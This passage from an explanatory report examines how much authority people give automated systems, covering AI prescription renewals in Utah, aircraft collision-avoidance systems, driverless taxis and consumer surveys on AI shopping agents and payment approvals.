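The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the device's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. This follows the position of the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' organisation, that developers of autonomous systems should be liable for the systems' misdiagnoses. A clinic is still responsible for using the device properly and ensuring that referred patients get care. Doctors have one less reason to insist on reading each image because they don't have to answer for the software's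 readings.

Patients' reluctance doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21 (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered an AI examination during a clinic visit completed it, compared with 22% of those who received the usual referral to an eye specialist. The trial measured convenience as much as trust, because patients had to go elsewhere to see the specialist. The families had also agreed to take part in research. But if many patients strongly objected to being diagnosed by AI, some would probably have declined the examination.

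Uptake was still slow. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for autonomous eye screening up to mid-2023, although tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. A clinic has to buy a camera, train staff, fit the test into a visit and recover the cost from a modest payment per patient. Regulators had already given permission and the manufacturer had taken on the liability, so it was probably the decisions of clinics and insurers that limited deployment.

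### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state suspended some of its rules for the company under a "regulatory mitigation agreement". *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, all for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

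The agent can only renew prescriptions a licensed provider has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It checks for warning signs such as drug interactions, then either sends the order to a pharmacy or passes the case to a physician. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that patients pay $4 per renewal, and that those the system doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a doctor.

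The agreement withdraws the physician's veto in stages. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes them as follows:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the AI has made it.
- A third phase then follows.

Medical Economics gives a different threshold, 250 decisions in each drug class, which would keep physicians involved for longer. Pharmacists can still send any renewal to a Doctronic physician.

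The move from the first stage to the second transfers the authority. A physician who reviews a renewal afterwards can correct it, but the patient may already have taken the tablets. A late correction is good enough if the renewal was merely unnecessary, but not if it led to a dangerous interaction that causes harm within days.

Even if physicians found no serious errors among 250 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, with 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or 240 errors in 100,000 renewals. These limits assume that reviewers notice every error and that later patients resemble the early ones. If the dangers differ between drug classes, such as antidepressants and blood-pressure tablets, counting separately for each class would make more sense.

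The results from the first five months were more mixed. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget, the system sent the other 28% to a physician without recommending renewal. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI and the physician would agree on about 655 renewals, and the physician would not approve another 65 as they stood.

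An agent that acted alone with this rate of disagreement would have sent about one renewal in eleven against a doctor's judgment. A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error, since the physician may have been overcautious. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has started an independent review.

The company wants to remove the veto because of its cost. If a review takes a physician three minutes at $150 an hour, it costs $7.50. With disagreement in 9% of cases, the company spends about $83 for each disagreement it finds. Preventing one hospital stay would save enough to pay for many reviews, so the veto is probably worth keeping at this error rate. But each review would cost almost twice what the patient pays for the renewal, and a service that charges so little can't keep a doctor in every case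 for long.

Physicians have objected to both the plan and how the state introduced it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme from the news, and that 11 of them asked the state in March to halt it. They warned about side effects and drug interactions. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, recalled the state's message as "And no, you don't have a say in it." Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversee the pilot.

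The state replied that a physician reviews every recommendation during the first phase, according to ACDIS, an association for clinical documentation specialists. This doesn't address concerns about the later phases, when the review moves or ends. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, acknowledged the current safeguard but objected to the later phases. It argues that a doctor handling a renewal request may discover that the patient's condition has worsened or that a drug is causing harm.

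This objection is stronger than the claim that AI will misread the records, because a more accurate system wouldn't fully address it. A patient may not have told anyone about the new symptom, so it wouldn't be in the records. But a busy physician who renews a prescription without seeing the patient wouldn't discover it either, and patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking their medicine. A fair test would compare the AI with what would otherwise have happened, including late and missed renewals.

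Patients have had little part in the dispute. Nobody has to use the service, and renewing a prescription takes much less trust in a machine than a diagnosis does, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. In July, physicians were still reviewing every order, although Doctronic expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. The state's schedule was holding the agent back, and physicians' organisations were pressing to make it stricter. The FDA could add another limit, since it regulates medical devices and a state can't waive federal law.

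## Aircraft and driverless taxis that take the controls

Utah plans to stop requiring physicians to approve AI prescription renewals in advance after a few hundred patients, but airlines waited much longer before letting a trusted safety system do more than advise. Since the early 1990s, large American airliners have carried a collision-avoidance system (TCAS) that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In August 2009, European regulators first approved an airliner autopilot that could fly this manoeuvre. By September 2021, only 31% of Airbus A320-family aircraft were operating with the function, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

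### A system that gives instructions

The Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates their distance and height from the replies, and estimates when they will be closest. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory to help the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "descend", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

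TCAS therefore automates every stage of collision avoidance except carrying out the manoeuvre. The US Congress required it after a series of mid-air collisions, including one over Cerritos, California, that killed 82 people in 1986. Larger American airliners needed it by the end of 1993, and a European requirement took effect in 2000. The rules were less clear about what pilots should do if an air traffic controller contradicted TCAS.

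### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

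The crew had begun to descend on the orders of a controller who was entitled to give them, and who didn't know what TCAS had instructed the crews to do. The German accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew's decision therefore doesn't necessarily show that they trusted a person over a machine.

Similar conflicts had already occurred elsewhere. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published by Europe's air traffic management organisation in the month of the collision, describes two airliners flying towards each other at about 7,000 feet. A busy controller told one, a Boeing 737, to descend. A few seconds later, TCAS instructed the other crew to descend too. TCAS coordinates its advisories, so the 737's crew should have been climbing.

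The standard procedure, now set out in guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA (the airlines' trade association), is for pilots to disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory even if a controller has told them to do something else. Pilots may still refuse if they believe following it would be unsafe.

In practice, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gained authority over how to avoid a collision well before it could move the aircraft. The pilot does all the flying but has very little right to overrule it, which is almost the reverse of the booking assistant that waits for a tap on "confirm".

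### How often pilots comply

Pilots had a duty to follow TCAS advisories, but they didn't do so reliably. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from core European airspace to assess how pilots responded to 1,184 advisories over 12 months. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that eight seconds after the first advisory, pilots were following only 38% correctly. They had not followed nearly 24%, and in 33% they had flown in the opposite direction.

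The problem is worse when two crews depend on each other. If both crews received an advisory and responded independently at these rates, both would respond correctly in only 14% of encounters (0.38 × 0.38), and at least one would go the wrong way in 55% (1 − 0.67 × 0.67). This is a rough illustration, because real responses may not be independent and some encounters trigger an advisory in only one aircraft.

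Distrust is probably only part of the reason pilots don't comply. About half of the pilots instructed to climb or descend did not reach the required vertical speed, which suggests slow or timid flying more than refusal. A pilot who goes the wrong way may also have misread the display or already been following a controller's instructions. Radar data don't show which of these reasons applies, and EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the study can't show directly whether poor compliance makes flying less safe.

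Estimates of compliance from American radar data are somewhat higher for descents, at 59%, and 41% for climbs. American crews may disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they will stay clear of it, so some of the cases of non-compliance may be legitimate decisions. Michalski and Drozdowski also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or set to give only traffic advisories, so their crews get no instruction to follow.

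### Why good warnings lose their authority

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, such as by failing to check it, from disuse, which is relying on it too little. False alarms are an important cause of disuse, and they can be common even when a detector is very accurate.

Suppose a dangerous situation occurs with probability p, a detector catches a share d of the dangerous situations, and it goes off in a share f of the safe ones. Then

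share of alarms that are genuine = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

If one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 99% of the dangerous ones but also goes off in 1% of the safe ones, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. A pilot who learned to ignore its alarms would be right about 99% of the time, but ignoring a genuine one could be fatal. If the detector went off in only one safe situation in 10,000, about half of its alarms would be genuine.

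TCAS can also issue unnecessary alarms when it is working correctly. Olszta and Olson studied 36,689 advisories around five busy American airport areas because aviation organisations wanted fewer of them. One concern was that TCAS could issue an advisory when controllers had separated two aircraft safely and normally. An instruction to change height can then seem to the crew to interrupt a plan that was already working.

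### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

With ordinary TCAS, the pilot has to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand, although the autopilot could fly it more precisely. Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot because crews sometimes responded too weakly, too strongly or not as expected. If the autopilot is on when an advisory arrives, it flies the manoeuvre unless the pilot overrides it, as Flight International reported when the A380 got its approval. A pilot flying by hand gets guidance on the display instead.

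The function makes the response faster and more precise. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) reports a trial in Toulouse in which automation cut the response delay to at most four seconds. Four seconds is a large share of a warning that may last less than half a minute.

Pilots' representatives were open to automatic collision avoidance. *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a position paper by the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA), calls for a system that can either work through the autopilot or guide a pilot who flies by hand. Pilots could therefore fly the manoeuvre themselves or leave it to the autopilot, though they had little choice about whether to carry it out.

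Airbus has fitted the function to all A330s built since April 2012 and all A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. Older aircraft may need new wiring, computers and a paid upgrade before they can use it. The function therefore spread slowly after 2009 more because airliners stay in service for a long time than because pilots distrusted it. The delay before 2009 is harder to explain, because engineers also had to prove that an automatic response was safe.

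Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of what was happening and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to helping them choose an action.

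People can lose awareness of a situation as soon as a machine starts recommending what to do, even if they still carry it out themselves. By this account, the greatest risk to pilots' awareness came when TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, began telling them to climb or descend. Connecting it to the autopilot probably reduced their awareness less. A confirm button can therefore leave someone with formal authority but without the understanding they need to use it well.

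### A fighter that pulls itself out of a dive

F-16 pilots can fly into the ground because they become disoriented, concentrate on a target or lose consciousness in a tight turn. A warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, so the US Air Force lets the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, take over the controls.

The system compares the aircraft's position and direction with a stored map of the terrain. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began at that moment. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up sharply and then returns control. The pilot can cancel the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

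The hard part is deciding when the system should take control. If an F-16 is descending at 500 feet a second, starting the recovery two seconds earlier would leave about 1,000 feet more room. But fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, so a system that always left that much room would interrupt manoeuvres they had under control. The engineers therefore made it wait until a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so.

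Even so, pilots resisted it. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2017), an Air Force presentation, the system had been in development since at least 1983 and "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". Installation across the F-16 fleet began only in 2013. Resistance was only one reason for the delay, because the system also needed accurate terrain maps and navigation, as well as Air Force funding.

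Test pilots came to trust the system partly because it seldom activated when they didn't need it. They also wanted it to recover the aircraft much as they would have, and they wanted to see its reliability demonstrated. Niedober et al. (2014) studied the engineers who built it and found that culture and organisation influenced trust, as did the system's technical ability.

Recorded saves then provided evidence that tests could not. The first credited save was in Syria, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. In May 2016, a foreign pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness, and the system recovered his aircraft. That August, he met some of the people who had tested it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. By then, the Air Force credited the system with saving four pilots.

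The Air Force also declassified the cockpit video, which clearly showed what would otherwise have happened, according to AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. Such evidence is unusual for a safety system. When two crews follow TCAS instructions to change course and pass safely, nobody can be sure that they would have collided. There is much less doubt that a diving jet with an unconscious pilot would have crashed.

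Ho, Sadler and colleagues (*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, 2017) interviewed F-16 pilots after Auto-GCAS entered service and found that they generally accepted and trusted it. The saves probably helped, since other pilots could hear about them and watch the video. But pilots were also gaining experience with a system that rarely interfered, and the Air Force was explaining it to them. Without a group of pilots who had the system but never heard about the saves, we can't tell how much each factor mattered.

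### Trust in the machine against trust in oneself

An experienced fighter pilot may trust a recovery system and still expect to do better by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee and Moray, 1994) studied this comparison using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control the plant's pumps and heater manually or leave them to automatic controllers, some of which developed faults. The experimenters repeatedly asked participants how much they trusted the controllers and how confident they were in their own manual control.

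People generally used automatic control when their trust in it was greater than their confidence in themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true. In simplified form:

tendency to use automation = trust in automation − self-confidence + personal bias

Suppose someone with no preference for or against manual control rates their trust in the machine and their self-confidence from 0 to 10. If their trust is 7 and their self-confidence is 8, they will tend to keep control. If a bad day lowers their self-confidence to 5, they will tend to hand over control, even though their trust is still 7. Someone who strongly prefers manual control might keep it even then.

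This helps explain why people in the forecasting experiments stopped using a model after seeing it make errors, but kept relying on their own forecasts after making errors themselves. If bad forecasts barely reduce people's confidence in themselves, even a modest fall in their trust in the model can lead them to choose their own forecasts instead.

To accept Auto-GCAS, pilots only have to believe that it flies better than they would when unconscious or unaware of the ground. They might have resisted a system that required them to believe a computer flies better than they do in general. A programmer or doctor using AI is more often asked to give up decisions that they feel perfectly able to make.

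### What Americans say about driverless cars

Most Americans drive, and most say they would not feel comfortable leaving it to a machine. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, the answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely comfortable | 3% |
| Very comfortable | 4% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 16% |
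| Not too comfortable | 28% |
| Not at all comfortable | 43% |

In an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 61% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle, and 13% said they would trust one. In another poll, reported in CoMotion's *Robotaxis' public opinion problem*, 53% said they would never ride in one, though most respondents had had no chance to try the service.

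Public opinion of driverless cars has not consistently improved as the cars have spread. In a Gallup poll from autumn 2025, reported by the Miami Herald, 13% of Americans thought driverless vehicles would be the safest option, down from 18% in 2018. About 19% would want to own or lease one, the same as in 2018. More people, 31%, expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming—for Everyone Else*.

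Pew found that 5% of U.S. adults ever ride in driverless cars, and Gallup found that about 10% had done so. With about 270 million adults in the country, Gallup's figure would mean some 27 million riders. But by February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest American operator, had provided only slightly more than 20 million rides, many of them to repeat customers. Some rides carry several people, and other companies have run services, but some respondents probably counted cars with driver assistance.

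### Half a million rides a week

Many people still pay for the rides. Waymo provided 15 million in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. It was providing more than 400,000 a week in February 2026 and operated in 15 American cities by October. In November, the company said it was providing more than half a million rides a week on surface streets alone.

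Waymo's ride growth has slowed in California, its largest market. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that the company provided about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than at the previous peak in April. Cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, although Waymo was also preparing to serve new areas.

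Waymo's safety record looks good, at least for ordinary driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Several of the researchers work for Waymo, so independent replication would be useful. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. That count includes any contact, however minor.

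Waymo's remote staff still helped cars about four times per 100 rides in California that quarter. The company says these staff answer questions or suggest a path while the software keeps control of the driving. This reverses the usual roles, since a human gives the advice and a machine has the authority to act.

### Losing permission for freeways only

A system that performs well on average can still have a specific weakness. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from freeways starting 11 November, calling its operations there an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

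It was the second such stop in a year. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, suspended them in May after similar incidents, recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software fix and resumed in late July. The November incidents suggest the fix was incomplete.

Lee and See's (2004) *Trust in Automation* is useful for judging the state's decision. They argue that people should match their trust to what a system can do, which they call calibration. They also argue that trust should change noticeably with differences in capability, and apply to particular functions and circumstances instead of the whole system. Passengers fail to separate freeway from city driving if they refuse all Waymo rides because of the freeway incidents, or ignore those incidents because city rides went well.

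California withdrew Waymo's authority only where the evidence of danger was strongest. The company can get it back by showing that its cars detect and respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Withdrawing authority selectively works better than a single yes-or-no permission, but it depends on the regulator finding the weakness before someone gets hurt. Waymo said the recent freeway encounters on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

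Riders kept using the service after the first suspension. Weekly rides in California were about 9% lower in July and August than in June, then rose by 24% in September as freeway access returned. This response was milder than people's rejection of forecasting models after seeing them err, but most riders had at most read about the errors, and their own trips had probably gone well. Some of the dip may also have come from slower routes rather than lost trust.

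### What one ride can change

Experience with automated vehicles makes some people more willing to accept them. In *What drives people to accept automated vehicles? Findings from a field experiment* (2018), Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave 300 students in China a ride in an automated car and surveyed them before and after. After the ride, the students trusted the technology more and saw it as more useful. Liu and Xu found in *Public attitude toward self-driving vehicles on public roads* (2020) that direct experience made people with mixed feelings more positive.

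These were research rides, so the results may not carry over to a busy city. Students who agree to ride in an experimental car are probably less afraid than the 43% of Americans who are not at all comfortable with the idea. Comparing paying riders with non-riders would be even less informative, because people who already trust the technology are more likely to book. A stronger test would offer free rides to a random half of a group that included reluctant people, and measure later bookings as well as opinions.

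There is also a limit to what a rider can learn. At 6.0 collisions per million miles and an average trip of 4.25 miles, a passenger would take about 39,000 rides for each collision:

1,000,000 / (6.0 × 4.25) = 39,216

Someone who took 100 rides would have about a 0.3% chance of being in a collision. If the cars crashed ten times as often, the chance would still be only about 2.5%, so almost every rider would have the same reassuring experience. A pleasant trip shows that the car brakes smoothly and finds the right address, but it provides almost no evidence about how often serious crashes happen. Only records from millions of miles can provide that evidence.

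Here, misuse becomes as much of a concern as disuse. After a few trips, a rider who was irrationally afraid may come to trust the taxi about as much as it deserves, but one who had reasonable doubts about freeways might lose them for no good reason.

### How a service can grow while most people refuse

Frequent customers add to ride totals with every trip but count only once in a poll. In a town of 100 adults where five people each take four driverless rides a week, the service provides 20 rides. If five more people start doing the same, the total doubles to 40, but a poll of the whole town would still show that 90% of adults never use the service.

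The national figures also leave Waymo enough potential customers. At half a million rides a week, Waymo would need only 500,000 regular customers taking one ride each, or about 0.2% of American adults. Pew's 7% who would be extremely or very comfortable come to about 19 million people. Most of them live outside the service area, but if one in six lived inside it, Waymo would have more than three million potential customers, six times as many as it would need.

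Many of Waymo's customers seem to come back often. In June 2026, the company introduced an invitation-only membership for its most frequent riders, with a monthly fee, priority pickups and money back on trips (Waymo, 2026). But *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, had recently used a driverless ride service.

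YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the company had declined during the year, while more of them would consider using it. These changes may have occurred in different people, but someone can also dislike a company and still use its service because it is available late at night.

A taxi passenger has another reason to accept a driverless car. The choice is between a human driver and a machine, so the passenger gives up no control by choosing the machine. Someone who buys a driverless car for their own commute gives up driving, which may partly explain why so few people want one. People in the airline-passenger experiment were likewise slower to give up their own estimates than a stranger's.

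People who refuse to ride in driverless taxis still matter, because they vote and share the road with them. A small group of enthusiastic customers can keep a service growing only while officials allow it to operate. In a survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans thought communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars*, 39% expected driverless cars to have a negative effect on road safety and 19% expected a positive one.

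### Who can take control back

The aircraft systems and the taxi differ in who gives permission and what the person on board can do about it.

| System | Who lets it act | How often users see it act | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS connected to the autopilot | Regulators approve it and airlines buy it | Rarely | Override the autopilot and fly |
| F-16 ground-collision recovery | The Air Force installs it | Hardly ever | Cancel the recovery |
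| Driverless taxi | Regulators license it and passengers book it | On every ride | End the trip, but not drive |

Pilots had little say over whether their employer installed the equipment, but they could take control at any moment. Passengers in driverless taxis choose whether to ride, but once the car is moving they can only ask it to stop. In the Texas survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, which a driverless taxi doesn't let them do.

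An override only helps someone who can use it in time. An F-16 pilot has trained for years and was flying the aircraft a moment earlier, but a taxi passenger who had been answering emails or drinking would have to understand the traffic and take the wheel within seconds. Giving that passenger control could make a crash more likely, even if it made the ride feel safer. A stop button suits passengers better, although stopping on a freeway can also be dangerous.

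The construction workers on the California freeway hadn't agreed to share the road with a driverless car, and they had no booking to cancel or button to press. A passenger's confidence in the car didn't protect them. Only the regulator could withdraw permission on their behalf.

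## AI that recommends purchases and AI that pays

Shoppers are reluctant to let an AI agent order for them, even when a wrong order would hurt nobody and could usually be returned, as with detergent. Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) reports that 31% of American consumers would let AI narrow down their choices of household supplies, but at most 11% would let it make the purchase decision, even for such lower-stakes products. The survey had only 322 respondents, so the 11% could be off by about 3 points either way, but a gap of at least 20 points is too wide to be explained by sampling error.

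### What three surveys asked

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, ran its survey in January 2026. That same month, Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries for *Talk to my AI agent*, a report for their employer, the consulting firm Accenture. They asked how involved a personal AI agent should be in each step of a purchase. Respondents could choose to handle the step themselves, work on it with the agent, let the agent do it but "validate before AI takes action", or leave it to the agent completely, with "no need for me to be involved".

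Visa commissioned the third survey, the *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index* (2026). PYMNTS Intelligence asked 5,241 consumers in the US, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates which shopping tasks they would hand to an agent and on what conditions.

| Survey | Paid for by | Help with choosing | Buying after approval | Buying without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Gartner | 31% | – | At most 11% |
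| Wright and colleagues | Accenture | 85% | 32% | 9% |
| PYMNTS Intelligence | Visa | 56% | 44% | 61%, on some condition |

Wright and colleagues also found that 74% would let an agent carry out specific instructions, such as reordering a product or renewing a subscription. These tasks involve spending money, so many people seem willing to let an agent pay for something they have already chosen. Support falls by 42 points when the agent chooses the product and the shopper approves it, and by another 23 when the agent buys without approval. Shoppers therefore seem at least as reluctant to hand over the choice of product as the payment.

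The share of respondents who would let an agent buy on its own varied only modestly by type of purchase. It was 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, and between 7% and 9% for every other type, including groceries and travel. Travel had ranked first when Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of a task people would hand over, but respondents to that question could have assumed they would still approve the booking.

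### Why the headline figures differ

In the Visa survey, PYMNTS Intelligence offered respondents eleven circumstances in which an agent might order something automatically. The most popular was a 24-hour cancellation window, with 22%, followed by a price below a preset level and the return of a hard-to-find item, with 20% each. The survey's 61% therefore seems to count everyone who accepted at least one circumstance, which may explain why it is so much higher than the 9% in Accenture's survey. It could include people who would let an agent buy a rare record when it comes back into stock but wouldn't let it do the weekly shop.

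Attitudes also vary by country. In the US, 31% would never let an agent order automatically, compared with 12% in Brazil and 9% in the Emirates.

Even the 44% figure for buying after approval is ambiguous. One PYMNTS Intelligence chart describes it as letting an agent start a purchase that the shopper approves. Elsewhere, PYMNTS reports that 48% of people earning over $100,000 would let an agent "start and complete purchases", which makes them 1.10 times as likely to do so as consumers overall. That implies a figure of about 44% for all consumers, so both descriptions probably refer to the same survey answer, and we can't tell whether respondents thought they could still reject a purchase.

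PYMNTS Intelligence also reports that just 6% would give an agent full discretion over a $300 purchase, but the question was about the payment method. Someone might let an agent buy a $300 chair and still insist on using a particular credit card.

Accenture found that 74% of respondents trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. That comparison leaves out the option of buying it themselves. In the airline-passenger experiment, people were also more willing to choose the algorithm over a stranger's estimate than over their own. Most people can therefore trust an agent more than a friend even though only 9% would let the agent buy on its own.

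The payments publication PYMNTS has run headlines suggesting both support for AI shopping agents and resistance to them. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* draws on a survey of 2,299 American adults, who nevertheless wanted controls and a way to reverse transactions. *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them* (June 2026) concluded that most people are reluctant to give up the final decision when the stakes are higher.

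The June article refers to PYMNTS Intelligence's *The New AI Handshake* (2026), a survey of 2,111 American adults. The survey's main question about control was whether AI should wait to be asked (preferred by 41%) or offer information unprompted (36%). This question is about who starts the conversation, and a shopper can welcome unprompted suggestions but still want to be the one who presses "buy".

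Accenture advises brands on preparing for AI agents, and Visa earns money from card payments, so both benefit if retailers expect agents to do more of the buying. This may have influenced which numbers they put first, but it doesn't seem to have inflated the most relevant one, since Accenture's 9% is lower than Gartner's 11%.

### What shoppers do with AI

AI advice is already common. In the Visa survey, 48% of online shoppers said they had used AI to research their most recent purchase.

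Many shoppers find they have to check AI's advice, which gives them some reason not to let it pay for them. In a Gartner survey of 846 American consumers in late 2025, 54% of those who had recently shopped with AI's help said they had needed to verify everything it told them, and 62% said the information ended up wasting their time.

Usage records show that people ask for shopping help from agents that could complete the purchase. Researchers from Perplexity and Harvard reported in December 2025 that courses and shopping for goods were the two largest subtopics among requests to Perplexity's browser agent, together making up 22%. A browser agent can fill a basket and check out, but users may only ask it to compare prices.

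The share of shopping conversations in which an agent completes a purchase can understate how often users let it pay, because most visits to a shop end without a purchase. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, the agent buys something in one and the user buys something by hand in another. The agent made half of the purchases, even though it bought something in only 1% of the conversations.

### Checkout inside a chatbot

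In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. It handled one item at a time, and the buyer confirmed the order, delivery and payment before the purchase went through. In March 2026, OpenAI went back to letting merchants use their own checkouts and said the first version had not been flexible enough.

A refusal to let AI act alone can't explain this, because buyers had to approve each purchase themselves. They may still have disliked paying in a chat window. In the Visa survey, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 35% would give it access to their saved payment details.

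Merchants also had reservations. In a survey of 1,185 merchants for the same study, PYMNTS Intelligence found that 35% wanted to keep control of the checkout and 41% worried that agents would redirect customers to competitors. But more saw agents that complete the checkout as an opportunity (44%) than as a threat (25%), and only 10% would refuse to take part in agent shopping on any terms.

Poor product data looks like a bigger obstacle, since only 15% of merchants had structured data ready for agents. An agent that can't reliably read a shop's stock, sizes and delivery costs will make mistakes at checkout, even if everyone is willing to use it. OpenAI's stated reason also points to the merchants' side more than to buyers' distrust.

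These explanations are hard to separate. A merchant has little reason to prepare data for agents if it fears losing customers to a competitor or sees little demand for agent shopping. Of 150 acquirers, the companies that process card payments for merchants, 43% named uncertain consumer demand as a barrier to agent shopping, and 68% named uncertainty about regulation. If many buyers had used Instant Checkout, merchants would probably have found a way to supply the data.

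### Limits, approvals and refunds

A user can authorize an agent to spend a limited amount, such as $10, whereas an action like sending an apology can't be partly authorized. Payment systems can therefore divide authority more finely than most of the experiments did.

In the Visa survey, 37% of respondents said they would need to approve every purchase before they were comfortable with an autonomous agent. Another condition, easy cancellation or reversal, was chosen by 33%, while 32% wanted a day to cancel without penalty and 28% wanted to set spending limits. The most common condition, chosen by 40%, was human support if something went wrong. Respondents could choose several conditions, so these groups overlap, but many people seem to care as much about undoing a purchase as about approving it.

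If a spending limit is only $50 per purchase, a faulty agent could place twenty orders and spend $1,000. A monthly limit of $200 would cap the month's loss at that amount. A rule that requires approval above $50 has a similar weakness, because an agent could split a $120 order into three orders of $40, so the rule should apply to the total. The earlier calculation of a veto's value suggests an approval threshold of about $31 for an assistant that is right 98% of the time, since review was worthwhile above that amount.

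A good refund policy raises that threshold considerably. In the earlier example, a $0.50 review that catches 80% of errors prevents an expected loss of $3.20 on a $200 purchase. If the buyer can return a wrong item and lose only $10 in postage and time, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $10 = $0.16, which is less than the review costs. The refund policy helps only if the buyer notices the mistake before the return deadline. A buyer who never looks at the orders could miss an unwanted subscription for months.

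A refund policy protects shoppers only if somebody pays the refund. When PYMNTS Intelligence asked consumers who should be mainly responsible for a fraudulent or incorrect purchase by an agent, 37% chose the agent itself, 25% the retailer and 20% the bank or card issuer. Acquirers mostly held merchants responsible for refunds. Until these expectations match, shoppers have a practical reason to prefer payment methods whose dispute procedures they know. PYMNTS Intelligence's *From Assistive to Agentic AI* (2026) found that shoppers interested in buying through AI still trust familiar cards and card networks at checkout.

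### One purchase, with the buyer and without

A bank that receives a payment from an agent needs to know whether the customer allowed it. The September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates for this, which are digitally signed records of what the buyer has permitted. A mandate could, for example, record that a traveller has permitted an agent to buy a black cabin bag for no more than $120.

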